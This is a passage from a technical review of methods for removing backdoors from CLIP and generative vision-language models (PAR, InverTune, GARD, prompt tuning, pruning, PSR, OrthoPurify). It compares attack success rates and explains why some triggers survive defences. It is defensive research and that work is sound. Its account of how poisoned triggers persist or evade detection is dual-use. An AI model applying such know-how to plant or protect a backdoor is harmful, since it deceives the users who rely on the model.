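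A possible reason is that some stronger objectives already combine the contrastive loss with comparisons between images and their augmented copies. A backdoor that forms under such an objective has formed despite the same kind of training that CleanCLIP applies later. When Bansal and colleagues used the combined loss during poisoned training, most of their backdoors still formed easily, which is consistent with this explanation.

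CleanCLIP lowered ASR to 17% on the 400-million-pair model, which does not contradict this finding. Although that model was accurate, its backdoor came from a short fine-tuning run at the end. Verma and colleagues planted theirs during the original training, which is also when a backdoor would enter a model trained on unchecked web data. The choices that make such a model accurate may also make its backdoor harder to remove.

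## Removal methods for CLIP that go beyond clean data and augmentation

CleanCLIP depends on distortions that happen to resemble the trigger. Newer methods avoid this in three ways. PAR moves the model's embeddings away from those of the poisoned model. InverTune and its successor GARD search for inputs that expose the backdoor and train the model to resist them. Prompt tuning leaves the poisoned weights unchanged and trains a few added vectors to counteract the trigger.

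### PAR: moving away from the poisoned model

Singh and colleagues designed PAR (Perturb and Recover) on the assumption that moving the model's vectors far enough from their poisoned positions breaks the link between trigger and target. The defender keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model as a reference.

1. The defender draws a batch of *N* clean image-text pairs and mildly alters some of the images with random noise or a very small blanked-out square.
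2. The frozen copy and the model under repair both encode the batch.
3. A program computes the average squared distance between the two models' image vectors, and does the same for their text vectors.
4. The optimiser lowers the ordinary contrastive loss while increasing these two distances. Each distance drops out of the loss once it passes a threshold τ.

Writing *P* for the poisoned copy's vectors, the distances and the loss are

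$$S_I=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\lVert I_j-I_j^{P}\rVert^2,\qquad S_T=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\lVert T_j-T_j^{P}\rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{PAR}=\mathcal{L}_{CLIP}-\frac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{1}[S_I\le\tau]\,S_I+\mathbb{1}[S_T\le\tau]\,S_T\Big)$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Early in training, the contrastive loss rises because the model loses its old alignment between images and captions. Once the distances reach the threshold, training mostly restores that alignment. If a later batch drifts back towards the poisoned model, the distance term switches on again.

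All the vectors have length one, so the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2 × cosine similarity. It ranges from 0 for identical vectors to 4 for opposite ones. Singh and colleagues set τ to 2.15, which corresponds to a cosine of −0.075, or an angle of about 94°. The repaired model's vector for a photograph is therefore, on average, slightly more than a right angle away from the poisoned model's vector for it.

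CLIP can still work after such a large move because it depends only on the angles between image vectors and text vectors. If both encoders rotated all their vectors in the same way, every image would still match the same captions. A large move therefore doesn't guarantee a repair. For example, a shared rotation of 94° would satisfy the threshold but leave accuracy, the contrastive loss and the backdoor unchanged. Training evidently doesn't produce this solution, since the ASR falls in practice, but how much of the backdoor a given run removes can only be determined by experiment.

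### How well PAR works

Singh and colleagues used PAR to repair the poisoned models from their CleanCLIP tests, again with 250,000 clean pairs. The table shows the attack success rate afterward, based on the model's first choice on ImageNet and its top five captions on COCO.

| Trigger | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, COCO | ViT-B/32, ImageNet | ViT-B/32, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch (BadNet) | 6.3% | 6.5% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
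| Striped patch | 42.4% | 20.9% | 50.1% | 51.6% |
| Noise overlay (Blended) | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Striped overlay | 0.1% | 5.0% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Triangle overlay | 10.3% | 24.1% | 15.9% | 91.5% |
| Text overlay | 18.1% | 11.4% | 37.3% | 45.4% |
| BadCLIP | 30.4% | 31.2% | 18.2% | 27.1% |

PAR had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than CleanCLIP in nearly every test, at about the same accuracy. The largest improvement was on the triangle overlay with ViT-B/32 in ImageNet classification, where the ASR was still 91.4% after CleanCLIP. Against BadCLIP on ViT-B/32, however, PAR was hardly better than CleanCLIP (18.2% versus 19.6%).

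With the triangle overlay on ViT-B/32, the outcome also depended heavily on the task. The target was the first choice on only 15.9% of triggered ImageNet pictures but appeared among the top five captions for 91.5% of triggered COCO pictures. The model's top-ranked caption was correct for only 2.1% of those COCO pictures, compared with 43.4% of clean ones. A defender who tested only classification would think this repair had mostly succeeded.

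Some of PAR's advantage comes from its learning-rate schedule and mild augmentations rather than its distance term. The learning rate starts high and falls in two stages. With CleanCLIP's schedule, the ASR of the striped overlay on ResNet-50 was 25.4% rather than 0.1%, though accuracy was higher, at 55.1% rather than 53.5%. With blanked-out squares as the only augmentation, the ASR was 18.7%, and with only random noise it was 0.2%. Random noise may be especially good at disrupting faint stripes one pixel wide, although Singh and colleagues present PAR as free of bias towards particular triggers.

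Results also vary between runs. Over three runs on the striped patch with ResNet-50, the ASR averaged 42.4%, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points. That variation is large enough to matter to a defender who will repair a model only once, although Singh and colleagues call it marginal.

PAR needs a lot of clean data to remove patch backdoors. On ResNet-50, the striped patch's ASR after PAR was still 76.8% with 50,000 pairs and 56.0% with 100,000, while the striped overlay's fell to 13.4% and 0.5%. Generated image-text pairs can replace real ones, with some loss of accuracy. The data also has to be clean. When Singh and colleagues included 50 poisoned images in a set of 250,000, the striped overlay's ASR after PAR rose from 0.1% to 10.7%.

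PAR again beat CleanCLIP on larger and newer models, but with a greater loss of accuracy. On ViT-L/14, it cut ASR to 0.0% for the striped patch and 17.0% for the text overlay, while accuracy fell from roughly 73.5% to 65.5%. On SigLIP, the ASRs for the two triggers after PAR were still 36.6% and 30.9% on ImageNet, and about 60% for both in caption retrieval. Singh and colleagues did not tune the threshold for SigLIP, so better results may be possible.

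PAR requires about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary CLIP training on the same data because of the extra pass through the frozen copy. It also lowers accuracy when the model has no backdoor, reducing a clean ResNet-50 model's ImageNet accuracy from 59.6% to 54.3%.

### InverTune: reconstructing a trigger and training against it

A defender who knew the trigger could remove the backdoor by training the model to treat an image the same way with and without the trigger. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026) tries to build a working substitute for the unknown trigger. The method has three steps.

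**Inferring the target.** The defender computes a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that makes the model misclassify as many different images as possible. The search doesn't specify which wrong class the model should choose. In a backdoored model the attacker's target is usually the easiest wrong answer to produce, so the pattern tends to push images towards it. The defender classifies a set of images with and without the pattern, using the 1,000 ImageNet class names, and picks the class whose share of predictions rises most:

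$$y_t=\arg\max_y\big(P_{adv}(y)-P_{clean}(y)\big)$$

For a BadCLIP backdoor targeting "mushroom", the number of images out of 50,000 that the model labelled "mushroom" rose from 6 to 48,623. The next largest rise was 2.13 percentage points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom.

**Reconstructing a trigger.** The defender then searches for a pattern *t* and a mask *m* that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. Applied to an image *x*, they give

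$$\tilde{x}=m\odot t+(1-m)\odot x$$

The search minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{inv}=5\,\mathcal{L}_{align}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{emb}+\mathcal{L}_{sim}+0.01\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term moves the altered image's vector towards the inferred target's caption. The second keeps that vector close to the original image's vector, the third keeps the picture visually similar, and the fourth keeps the mask small. The reconstructed trigger need not look like the attacker's as long as it activates the backdoor. Across six attacks, the reconstructed triggers succeeded on 76% to 91% of images, compared with 80% to 98% for the real ones.

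**Tuning the affected neurons.** The defender runs clean images and copies with the reconstructed trigger through the model and measures how much each layer's average activation changes. The method selects layers whose change exceeds the mean by more than one standard deviation. Within them, a clustering algorithm splits the neurons into two groups, and the method retains the group that responds more strongly. Training then updates only those neurons, for 200 steps, with the loss

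$$\mathcal{L}_{tune}=\sum_{i}\big(a_i^{clean}-a_i^{triggered}\big)^2+0.5\,\lVert s(x)-s_{orig}(x)\rVert^2$$

*a* is a neuron's activation, and *s* is the set of similarities between a clean image and the captions. The first term makes the neurons respond similarly to both versions of an image. The second term keeps the model's behaviour on clean images close to the original model's. The method selected only the last of four stages in ResNet-50 and two blocks near the middle of ViT-B/32.

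The whole process takes about two hours on one consumer graphics card. It uses 50,000 ImageNet images, but the final step needs only 64 of them. Sun and colleagues tested it on ResNet-50 with "mushroom" as the target. This comparison adds BadEncoder, an attack that makes a white square the backdoor trigger by fine-tuning the image encoder without captions.

| Attack | ASR with no defence | CleanerCLIP | PAR, as Sun and colleagues ran it | InverTune |
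|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 87.73% | 3.87% | 6.03% | 0.02% |
| Blended | 96.35% | 11.38% | 0.16% | 0.14% |
| SIG | 82.57% | 9.89% | 22.94% | 0.28% |
| WaNet | 96.18% | 10.94% | 4.51% | 0.09% |
| BadEncoder | 80.13% | 0.19% | 2.27% | 1.02% |
| BadCLIP | 98.36% | 21.16% | 17.78% | 0.49% |
| Clean accuracy | 53.1–58.7% | 51.6–52.6% | 51.0–54.3% | 53.5–56.1% |

InverTune also reduced BadCLIP's ASR to 1% or less on three other image encoders. On a clean model, it lowered accuracy only slightly, from 59.69% to about 59.1%. The perturbation indicated a different class in each run on the clean model, and the reconstructed triggers worked on fewer than 0.2% of images. InverTune is therefore less risky than PAR for a defender who is unsure whether a model is poisoned.

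#### Which steps matter

Sun and colleagues tested whether the reconstruction step was necessary by skipping it and tuning the neurons with the universal perturbation instead. This raised the average ASR over the six attacks from 0.13% to 53.21%. Perturbations aimed at "mushroom" worked better than untargeted ones but still left BadCLIP's ASR at 33.42%. In their visualizations, the vectors of perturbed and triggered images formed separate clusters, although both lay close to the target caption. Training the model to resist perturbed images apparently does little to make it resist triggered ones.

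Without the alignment term, the reconstructed triggers worked on fewer than 1% of images. In the final step, removing the term that preserves normal behaviour cut the ASR to 0.004% but reduced accuracy to 0.12%. Doubling that term's weight raised BadCLIP's ASR from 0.49% to 5.86%.

#### When inversion fails

InverTune depends heavily on inferring the right target. To test this, Sun and colleagues gave it wrong labels for a model whose real target was "mushroom". The final ASR was still only 0.97% with "agaric", but it was 49.38% with "maillot", a swimsuit, and 78.88% with "bee". The correct class sometimes leads by only a small margin. For WaNet, "mushroom" rose by 26.38 points and "agaric" by 25.99, which would have been dangerously close if the runner-up had been an unrelated class.

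Another weakness is that the method considers only the 1,000 ImageNet classes as candidate targets, while an attacker can choose any phrase, such as a brand or a person's name. Sun and colleagues argue that the method would find a closely related class on the list, but their only evidence is one pair, "mushroom" and "agaric", and a brand name may have no closely related class.

InverTune also has difficulty with several backdoors in one model. When a model had four BadCLIP triggers, each with its own target, one round left three of them with ASRs between 20% and 24%. A second round reduced all four to 2.34% or less. Defenders do not know how many backdoors a model contains, so they would have to repeat the process until the inferred target no longer stood out. The method also failed to identify the target when the attacker had poisoned only 0.01% of the data, but that backdoor worked on just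 1.30% of images.

*GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) later reported the most serious failure. InverTune inferred the wrong target for BadVision, whose trigger is an imperceptible perturbation optimised across the whole picture, and the repair then largely failed. BadVision also trains the encoder to distinguish its real trigger from unrelated adversarial noise, which may help to hide the target from a search based on such noise. The trigger's coverage of the whole picture can't be the only reason for the failure, because InverTune identified the correct targets for Blended and SIG, whose triggers also cover the whole picture.

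### GARD: training on adversarial images without inferring a target

Wang and colleagues first examined what kinds of perturbation expose each backdoor. For each of 256 ImageNet photographs, they ran two searches for the change that moved the image's vector furthest from the original. One search could alter every pixel slightly, and the other could replace a 32 × 32 square in the centre. Neither search used the trigger or the target.

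On the BadVision model, the search over all pixels raised the target's average probability by 30.61 points more than a random starting perturbation did, while the search over the square raised it by only 0.03 points more. On the BadCLIP model, the gains were 0.11 points for all pixels and 3.43 for the square. The real BadCLIP trigger was a 16 × 16 patch in the bottom-right corner, so the square exposed the backdoor even though its size and position were wrong.

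GARD, short for Gradient-Guided Adversarial Representation Defense, turns both searches into training data. It alternates between finding the two worst perturbations for each image and training the encoder to give the perturbed images the same vectors as the clean original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GARD}=\lambda_{cm}\mathcal{L}_{CLIP}+\lambda_g\big[1-\cos(f(x^{g}),\bar f(x))\big]+\lambda_p\big[1-\cos(f(x^{p}),\bar f(x))\big]$$

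Here *f* is the image encoder, *x*<sup>g</sup> is the image with all its pixels perturbed, and *x*<sup>p</sup> is the image with a square replaced. The bar means that training treats the clean image's vector as fixed and moves the perturbed vectors towards it. This resembles CleanCLIP's comparison of an image with its distorted copy, but the distortion comes from a search for the model's weak points instead of a fixed list.

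With 20,000 ImageNet samples, GARD reduced the ASR below 1% in all 12 combinations of six attacks, including BadVision, and two image encoders. This result weakens Sun and colleagues' conclusion that trigger reconstruction is indispensable. Their test without reconstruction tuned a few neurons for 200 steps using one universal pattern computed before the repair began, whereas GARD trains for 10 epochs and computes new perturbations for each image as the model changes. Any of these differences could explain why adversarial images were enough for GARD.

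Neither the six attacks used to test InverTune nor those used to test GARD include the striped patch, which kept an ASR of 42.4% after PAR. Both methods worked against noise patches and optimised patches, and neither design depends on the patch's texture. They may well work against stripes too, although CleanCLIP also looked reliable until it was tested on a patch with a different texture.

### Prompt tuning with the poisoned weights left in place

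Prompt tuning trains a few extra input vectors, called prompts, while the model's weights stay frozen. Because it trains so few parameters, it can work with a handful of labelled images per class. Two methods use it against backdoors. One adds prompts to the image encoder, and the other changes the captions.

#### Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) observe in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* that small changes to a picture move CLIP's image vectors more than those of a classifier trained only on ImageNet. They attribute this to CLIP's huge and noisy training set, from which it learned many features that a particular task does not need. A trigger can exploit these features, so their method, RVPT, is designed to make the encoder drop them.

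RVPT works on CLIP models with a transformer as the image encoder. It leaves the first three layers alone and adds 50 trainable vectors to the input of each later layer. The model discards each layer's prompt outputs and supplies new prompts to the next layer. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}+\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{L-D}\sum_{d=D+1}^{L}\cos(c^{d},o^{d})$$

The first term is the standard classification loss on labelled images. In the second, *c*<sup>d</sup> is the encoder's summary vector for the image at layer *d* with the prompts, *o*<sup>d</sup> is the same vector without them, *L* is the number of layers and *D* is 3. Minimising the cosine pushes the two vectors apart, much as PAR does, but at every prompted layer and with no threshold. The classification loss preserves whatever helps distinguish the classes. Since the clean images don't contain the trigger, responding to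 it never helps with classification, and the repelling term discourages the encoder from retaining that response.

Zhang, He and colleagues tuned 0.27% of a ViT-B/32 model's parameters, using 16 labelled ImageNet images per class. TrojVQA, one of the attacks they used, normally places triggers in both the image and the text.

| Attack | ASR with no defence | CleanCLIP | RVPT | Accuracy before and after RVPT |
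|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 82.69% | 23.79% | 0.05% | 63.04%, 62.76% |
| Blended | 98.52% | 0.25% | 0.02% | 62.64%, 62.36% |
| ISSBA | 60.01% | 15.62% | 0.01% | 61.72%, 61.92% |
| WaNet | 87.18% | 11.10% | 0.03% | 62.42%, 62.48% |
| TrojVQA | 99.75% | 85.64% | 0.11% | 62.81%, 62.63% |
| BadCLIP | 99.83% | 89.70% | 2.76% | 61.33%, 61.81% |

After RVPT, the model also classified 53.90% of images correctly with the BadCLIP trigger present, compared with 55.34% for a clean model and 4.25% for CleanCLIP. RVPT reduced the attack success rates of BadNet and Blended to nearly zero with one labelled image per class. It required eight per class to reduce BadCLIP's rate to below 5%.

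#### Class-wise Backdoor Prompt Tuning

Kong and colleagues' method, CBPT, leaves the image encoder unchanged and replaces the fixed caption wording "a photo of a" with four trainable vectors for each class. They noticed that, in the embedding space, triggered images are close to the target caption but separate from genuine pictures of the target. Moving the caption embeddings in the right way should therefore stop triggered images from matching the target while genuine pictures still match it.

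The defender has no triggered images, so CBPT simulates them. For each clean image *x* it takes the most similar wrong class as a guess at the target. It then selects the picture of that class whose vector is furthest from that of *x*, and adjusts a small noise pattern δ for 10 steps to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL}=\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x_{pos})\big)$$

This moves the noisy image away from its original and towards the selected picture, *x*<sub>pos</sub>. CBPT then trains the prompts with three losses: a classification loss on clean and noisy images, a penalty on the probability of the guessed target for the noisy image, and a loss that keeps the predictions for the noisy and clean versions similar. The guess can differ from image to image, so CBPT, unlike InverTune, does not need a single target for the whole model.

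On ResNet-50, with 16 labelled images per class, CBPT cut the average ASR over seven attacks from 85.17% to 0.39%, while average accuracy went from 58.87% to 58.86%. BadCLIP's ASR fell from 98.81% to 0.54%. Choosing the furthest picture is important, because BadCLIP's ASR was 7.61% with a random picture and 24.71% with the nearest one. Longer prompts reduce ASR but also accuracy. Against BadCLIP, increasing the trainable vectors per class from one to 16 cut ASR from 3.42% to 0.44% and accuracy from 60.15% to 55.78%.

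The unchanged accuracy of both methods may hide a loss caused by the defence. Both train on labelled ImageNet pictures and take their main accuracy figures from ImageNet, whereas the undefended models classify without such training. Prompt tuning normally improves accuracy on the task it trains for, which could offset the loss. Comparing the defended models with a clean model after ordinary prompt tuning would show the size of any loss.

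### Whether prompt protection lasts

Both methods freeze the poisoned weights, so removing the prompts fully restores the backdoor. Anyone who copies only the weights, or loads them into software that ignores the prompts, gets the original backdoored model. PAR, InverTune and GARD change the weights themselves, so copying the weights also copies their repairs.

CBPT's protection is narrower still because it changes only the caption vectors, so a triggered picture keeps the same image vector. It would not protect a search engine that compares pictures with one another, or a classifier trained on the image encoder alone. If the attacker's target was missing from the original class list and a user later adds it with an ordinary caption, triggered images would probably match it again.

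RVPT changes the image vectors, so its protection can carry over to other tasks that use the prompted encoder. When Zhang, He and colleagues left the target class out of the tuning data, the ASR for BadNet, Blended and WaNet stayed at or below 0.33% on three datasets, and BadCLIP's rose from 2.76% to 3.39% on ImageNet. With prompts tuned on ImageNet, the three simpler attacks succeeded on 0.5% to 2.9% of images in two other datasets, Caltech101 and OxfordPets. The targets there, "accordion" and "samoyed", are also ImageNet classes, so neither test combined a new dataset with an unseen target class.

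The model's ordinary abilities carry over less well than its protection against backdoors. The table shows results for BadCLIP on four variants of ImageNet, using prompts tuned on standard ImageNet.

| Test set | ASR after RVPT | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 3.43% | 53.49% | 52.53% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 1.67% | 40.19% | 34.06% |
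| ImageNet-R, paintings, toys and other renditions | 6.75% | 65.49% | 57.37% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 12.84% | 30.80% | 16.84% |

These losses occur because RVPT removes features that don't help on the tuning images, and some of those features are useful elsewhere. CBPT also remained effective on ImageNet-V2, where the ASR was only 0.12 points higher than on standard ImageNet.

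Zhang, He and colleagues also placed a backdoored ViT-L/14 encoder inside LLaVA-1.5 and counted captions that mentioned the attacker's target. The attack succeeded on 95.12% of images without a defence, 81.21% after ordinary visual prompt tuning and none after RVPT. This shows that the repelling term removes the backdoor, rather than the prompts alone. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human captions, fell from 6.22 to 4.51, although they describe clean performance as preserved. The undefended result is also evidence against Singh and colleagues' argument that a CLIP backdoor would not work in a generative model that discards the text encoder.

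### How far the results can be compared

Most of these methods have been tested against BadCLIP, but ranking them by the reported results is unsafe because five groups ran CleanCLIP against this same attack and got different results.

| Tested by | Image encoder | BadCLIP ASR after CleanCLIP | After the group's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 40.1% | 30.4% (PAR) |
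| Xun and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 69.87% | 17.85% (CleanerCLIP) |
| Sun and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 75.17% | 0.49% (InverTune) |
| Kong and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 94.44% | 0.54% (CBPT) |
| Singh and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 19.6% | 18.2% (PAR) |
| Sun and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 79.36% | 0.17% (InverTune) |
| Zhang, He and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 89.70% | 2.76% (RVPT) |

Much of the spread probably comes from tuning. Singh and colleagues found that CleanCLIP left BadCLIP at 89.6% with the settings from the original BadCLIP work but at 40.1% with their own. Accuracy was almost the same (54.0% and 53.8%). Results for PAR have since varied in the same way. Sun and colleagues reported that its original settings did not reproduce the published performance on their larger dataset, so they changed the learning rates, starting at a tenth of the original value. On ViT-B/32, their version left BadCLIP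 at 76.37%, compared with 18.2% in the PAR paper. The groups also used different targets and planted the backdoor in different ways, so tuning may not explain the whole gap.

The reductions to about 1% are still worth taking seriously, because no plausible change in a baseline would produce reductions that large. The margins over competing methods are much less certain.

These results may also not hold for backdoors learned during the original training, because nearly all of them concern backdoors added to the public CLIP model by a short fine-tuning run. Singh and colleagues did test PAR on one model trained from scratch on poisoned data, and the ASR fell from 91.3% to 0.0%. But that model's accuracy was only 5.9%, so the result is weak evidence that PAR would work on the more accurate models on which Verma and colleagues found CleanCLIP ineffective.

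*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) proposes another fine-tuning method, EftCLIP, and also trains its models from scratch. The models use a ResNet-50 image encoder and 3 million image-text pairs, which matches the scale of Bansal and colleagues' small, weak models. The target is "umbrella", and the triggers tested include visible patches and WaNet's warping. A strong CLIP model that learned its backdoor during pre-training would be a harder test for all of these methods.

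## Removing a backdoor from the weights of a generative vision-language model

In most tests on generative models, the attacker plants the backdoor by briefly fine-tuning only the adapter of a public model. The defender therefore has few weights to repair and a clean version to compare them with. Clean fine-tuning doesn't use that clean version. It often leaves the backdoor intact, and when it does lower the attack success rate (ASR), it can ruin the model.

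### What clean fine-tuning does to an adapter

Yang and colleagues trained each backdoored adapter on 1,000 clean examples for two epochs, with a learning rate of 0.0002. The table shows their results for captioning with LLaVA-1.5 and question answering with Qwen3-VL, before and after this training.

| Attack | LLaVA captions, ASR | LLaVA captions, CIDEr | Qwen3-VL questions, ASR | Qwen3-VL questions, V-score |
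|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.41% → 98.44% | 121.48 → 134.64 | 100% → 7.23% | 84.24 → 58.01 |
| Blended | 97.85% → 93.16% | 129.98 → 137.22 | 97.46% → 0.20% | 83.56 → 8.66 |
| WaNet | 98.63% → 96.29% | 121.48 → 129.83 | 96.78% → 0% | 84.86 → 36.65 |
| ISSBA | 98.44% → 83.59% | 126.74 → 135.85 | 99.80% → 0% | 83.07 → 64.97 |
| TrojVLM | 100% → 96.09% | 107.66 → 128.21 | 100% → 0% | 83.72 → 37.30 |
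| VLOOD | 81.64% → 28.32% | 117.36 → 127.60 | 100% → 93.95% | 85.29 → 85.68 |

LLaVA's captions improved by 7 to 21 CIDEr points, but the ASR stayed above 83% for five of the six attacks. On visual questions, the ASR was still at least 87.50% for every attack.

The way a linear layer learns suggests why. The layer multiplies an input vector *v* by a weight matrix *W*. If *g*<sub>i</sub> is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output for input *v*<sub>i</sub>, the slope with respect to the weights is

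$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W}=\sum_i g_i\,v_i^{\top}$$

Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of this sum, so it changes the layer's response only to directions that occur in the clean inputs. If the trigger adds a component *z* at right angles to all of those inputs, then *v*<sub>i</sub><sup>⊤</sup>*z* = 0 for every *i*, and the layer responds to *z* exactly as before. In practice, trigger features overlap somewhat with clean ones, and the optimiser that Yang and colleagues used rescales the step for each weight, so the layer's response to the trigger does change. Their measurements suggest that the change is small. Clean fine-tuning left at least 93% of the squared size of the attacker's update along the weight directions they identified as carrying the backdoor.

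On Qwen3-VL, the ASRs are low mostly because fine-tuning damaged the model. Yang and colleagues suggest that it overwrote what the adapter had learned. A V-score of 8.66 is lower than a model would get by answering "yes" to every question, so the model had probably stopped producing short answers in the expected form. Its ASR of 0.20% is therefore little evidence that the trigger no longer works. The same learning rate may do more harm to Qwen3-VL because its adapter also feeds several intermediate layers of the language model.

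In *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested clean fine-tuning on the same two models and six attacks and got quite different results. The table compares the ASR after clean fine-tuning on captions.

| Attack | LLaVA, Yang and colleagues | LLaVA, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL, Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL, Liu and colleagues |
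|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 98.44% | 99.36% | 58.98% | 99.32% |
| TrojVLM | 96.09% | 93.46% | 96.09% | 97.30% |
| VLOOD | 28.32% | 98.68% | 91.02% | 91.76% |
| Blended | 93.16% | 0.00% | 19.34% | 0.02% |
| WaNet | 96.29% | 0.00% | 4.88% | 0.06% |
| ISSBA | 83.59% | 1.82% | 36.91% | 0.00% |

In tests by Liu and colleagues, the three attacks that use a patch remained almost as effective, while the three that alter the whole picture almost stopped working. CIDEr changed by less than one point. The argument about directions may explain the difference between the attacks. A noise patch gives a few visual tokens features unlike any in a clean photograph, so clean training has little effect on the model's response to them. A faint change to the whole picture shifts every token slightly, probably along directions that clean pictures also use.

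This pattern did not hold for visual questions with Qwen3-VL, where Liu and colleagues found that Blended and ISSBA also survived fine-tuning, with ASRs of 89.68% and 92.76%. Fine-tuning removed WaNet but cut the V-score from 80.43 to 0.20, a collapse like the one Yang and colleagues saw.

The two groups also started from different poisoned models. Before any defence, Qwen3-VL scored between 122 and 128 CIDEr in Liu and colleagues' tests and mostly between 66 and 79 in Yang and colleagues' tests. The first group's poisoned training had evidently taught the model to write short captions in the style of the COCO dataset, while the second group's mostly had not. How well clean fine-tuning works therefore seems to depend on how the attacker trained the model, which a defender usually does not know.

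### Pruning the adapter

Pruning removes the parts of a network that seem responsible for the backdoor. In an adapter, the part removed is usually a neuron or channel, which corresponds to one row of a weight matrix and produces one number in the layer's output. Yang and colleagues adapted three pruning methods that other researchers had designed for image classifiers.

Fine-Pruning assumes that the backdoor uses neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images. It measures each neuron's average activation on clean data and removes the least active ones. Yang and colleagues tried removing between 10% and 95% of the neurons, and chose the largest share that lowered clean performance by no more than 2.5%. They then fine-tuned the rest of the adapter on 1,000 clean samples for two epochs.

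Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) looks for neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights. It searches for the changes that most increase the loss on clean data, while training a mask that can scale down neurons to limit that increase. It then removes the neurons whose mask value is below 0.5. Yang and colleagues used 500 clean samples for LLaVA and 128 for Qwen3-VL, which needed more computing power.

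CLP, short for Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning, needs no data. It removes channels whose output can change sharply when the input changes slightly. For a row *w* of a linear layer, the limit on this change follows from the row's length:

$$|w\cdot v-w\cdot v'|\le\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v-v'\rVert$$

Yang and colleagues removed every row whose length exceeded the layer's average by more than one standard deviation.

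| Attack | Fine-Pruning, LLaVA captions | ANP, LLaVA captions | CLP, LLaVA captions | Fine-Pruning, Qwen3-VL questions | ANP, Qwen3-VL questions | CLP, Qwen3-VL questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 0.59% | 74.20% | 59.77% | 94.34% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | 86.91% | 86.00% | 51.76% | 62.50% | 96.88% | 93.36% |
| WaNet | 52.34% | 81.60% | 26.17% | 54.88% | 94.92% | 94.73% |
| ISSBA | 16.99% | 8.80% | 2.93% | 0% | 99.80% | 99.61% |
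| TrojVLM | 3.71% | 44.80% | 50.59% | 99.80% | 100% | 98.24% |
| VLOOD | 0.78% | 25.20% | 0.98% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Fine-Pruning did best on LLaVA captions, where it almost eliminated the three patch attacks that clean fine-tuning often leaves in place. But it failed against two of the same attacks on Qwen3-VL questions, and a defender could not have detected this from the clean scores. The V-scores there were between 84 and 88, and they rose for every attack except VLOOD, where the V-score fell by less than one point.

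ANP and CLP left the ASR above 93% for every attack on Qwen3-VL. For captions, ANP did not change any attack's ASR, even though it cut CIDEr from 79.20 to 32.45 on the TrojVLM model. Both methods ran with fixed settings, so better tuning might improve these results.

### Restoring rows to their public values

A defender who has the public adapter can reset suspicious rows to their original values instead of deleting them. Liu and colleagues' method, Perturb-Select-Restore (PSR), relies on their finding that the same small weight changes raise the loss on clean data more in a backdoored adapter than in a clean one.

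PSR gives each row a score θ between 0 and 1 and a small disturbance δ of at most 1.6%, and multiplies the row's output by θ(1 + δ). It alternates between two steps on 256 clean examples. One step finds the disturbances δ* that increase the loss most. The other adjusts the scores to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\delta^*)+0.5\,\mathcal{L}(\theta,0)+0.006\,\lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

The first term lowers the scores of rows that cause the most harm when disturbed. The second preserves normal performance, and the third lowers all scores slightly, so that only useful and stable rows keep high scores. PSR then replaces the lowest-scoring rows in each layer (30% of rows in the Qwen3-VL captioning tests) with the corresponding rows from the public adapter, and discards the scores and disturbances.

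This left an ASR of at most 1.70% in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack. CIDEr fell by less than five points in every captioning test. Clean scores were good, with the main exception of VLOOD on LLaVA questions, where the V-score fell from an already poor 41.60 to 26.57.

Restoring randomly chosen rows also worked surprisingly well. On LLaVA captions, it cut BadNet's ASR from 99.38% to 0.66%, though VLOOD's was still 34.08%. On Qwen3-VL captions, it left ASRs between 16.40% and 67.82%. Much of PSR's effect on LLaVA therefore comes from restoring a large part of the adapter, and its scoring matters more on Qwen3-VL. The backdoor in Qwen3-VL is also spread across layers. When Liu and colleagues restored rows in only one of the adapter's two groups of layers, the ASR was still between 31.30% and 97.52%.

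Restoring the selected rows to their public values also harmed captioning less than setting them to zero. In four Qwen3-VL captioning tests, zeroing the rows gave an ASR of 0% but a CIDEr between 97 and 118. Restoring them gave a CIDEr between 123 and 126.

Restoring every row reinstates the public adapter. This eliminated the backdoor in all four tests, but CIDEr was only 68.84 because the model also lost the caption style it had learned from fine-tuning. A partial repair is worthwhile only if it keeps something useful that this full reset would lose.

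### How OrthoPurify edits the weights

OrthoPurify, the method of Yang and colleagues, removes directions instead of rows. The response to a trigger can be spread across every row of a matrix, so deleting some rows may leave much of it in place. The method relies on singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the change that fine-tuning made to a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i\,v_i^{\top}$$

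Each right singular vector *v*<sub>i</sub> is a direction in the layer's input. If an input has a component of size *a* along that direction, the change adds *aσ*<sub>i</sub>*u*<sub>i</sub> to the layer's output. Fine-tuning changed the layer most in the directions with the largest σ<sub>i</sub>.

The method treats each weight matrix in the adapter as follows.

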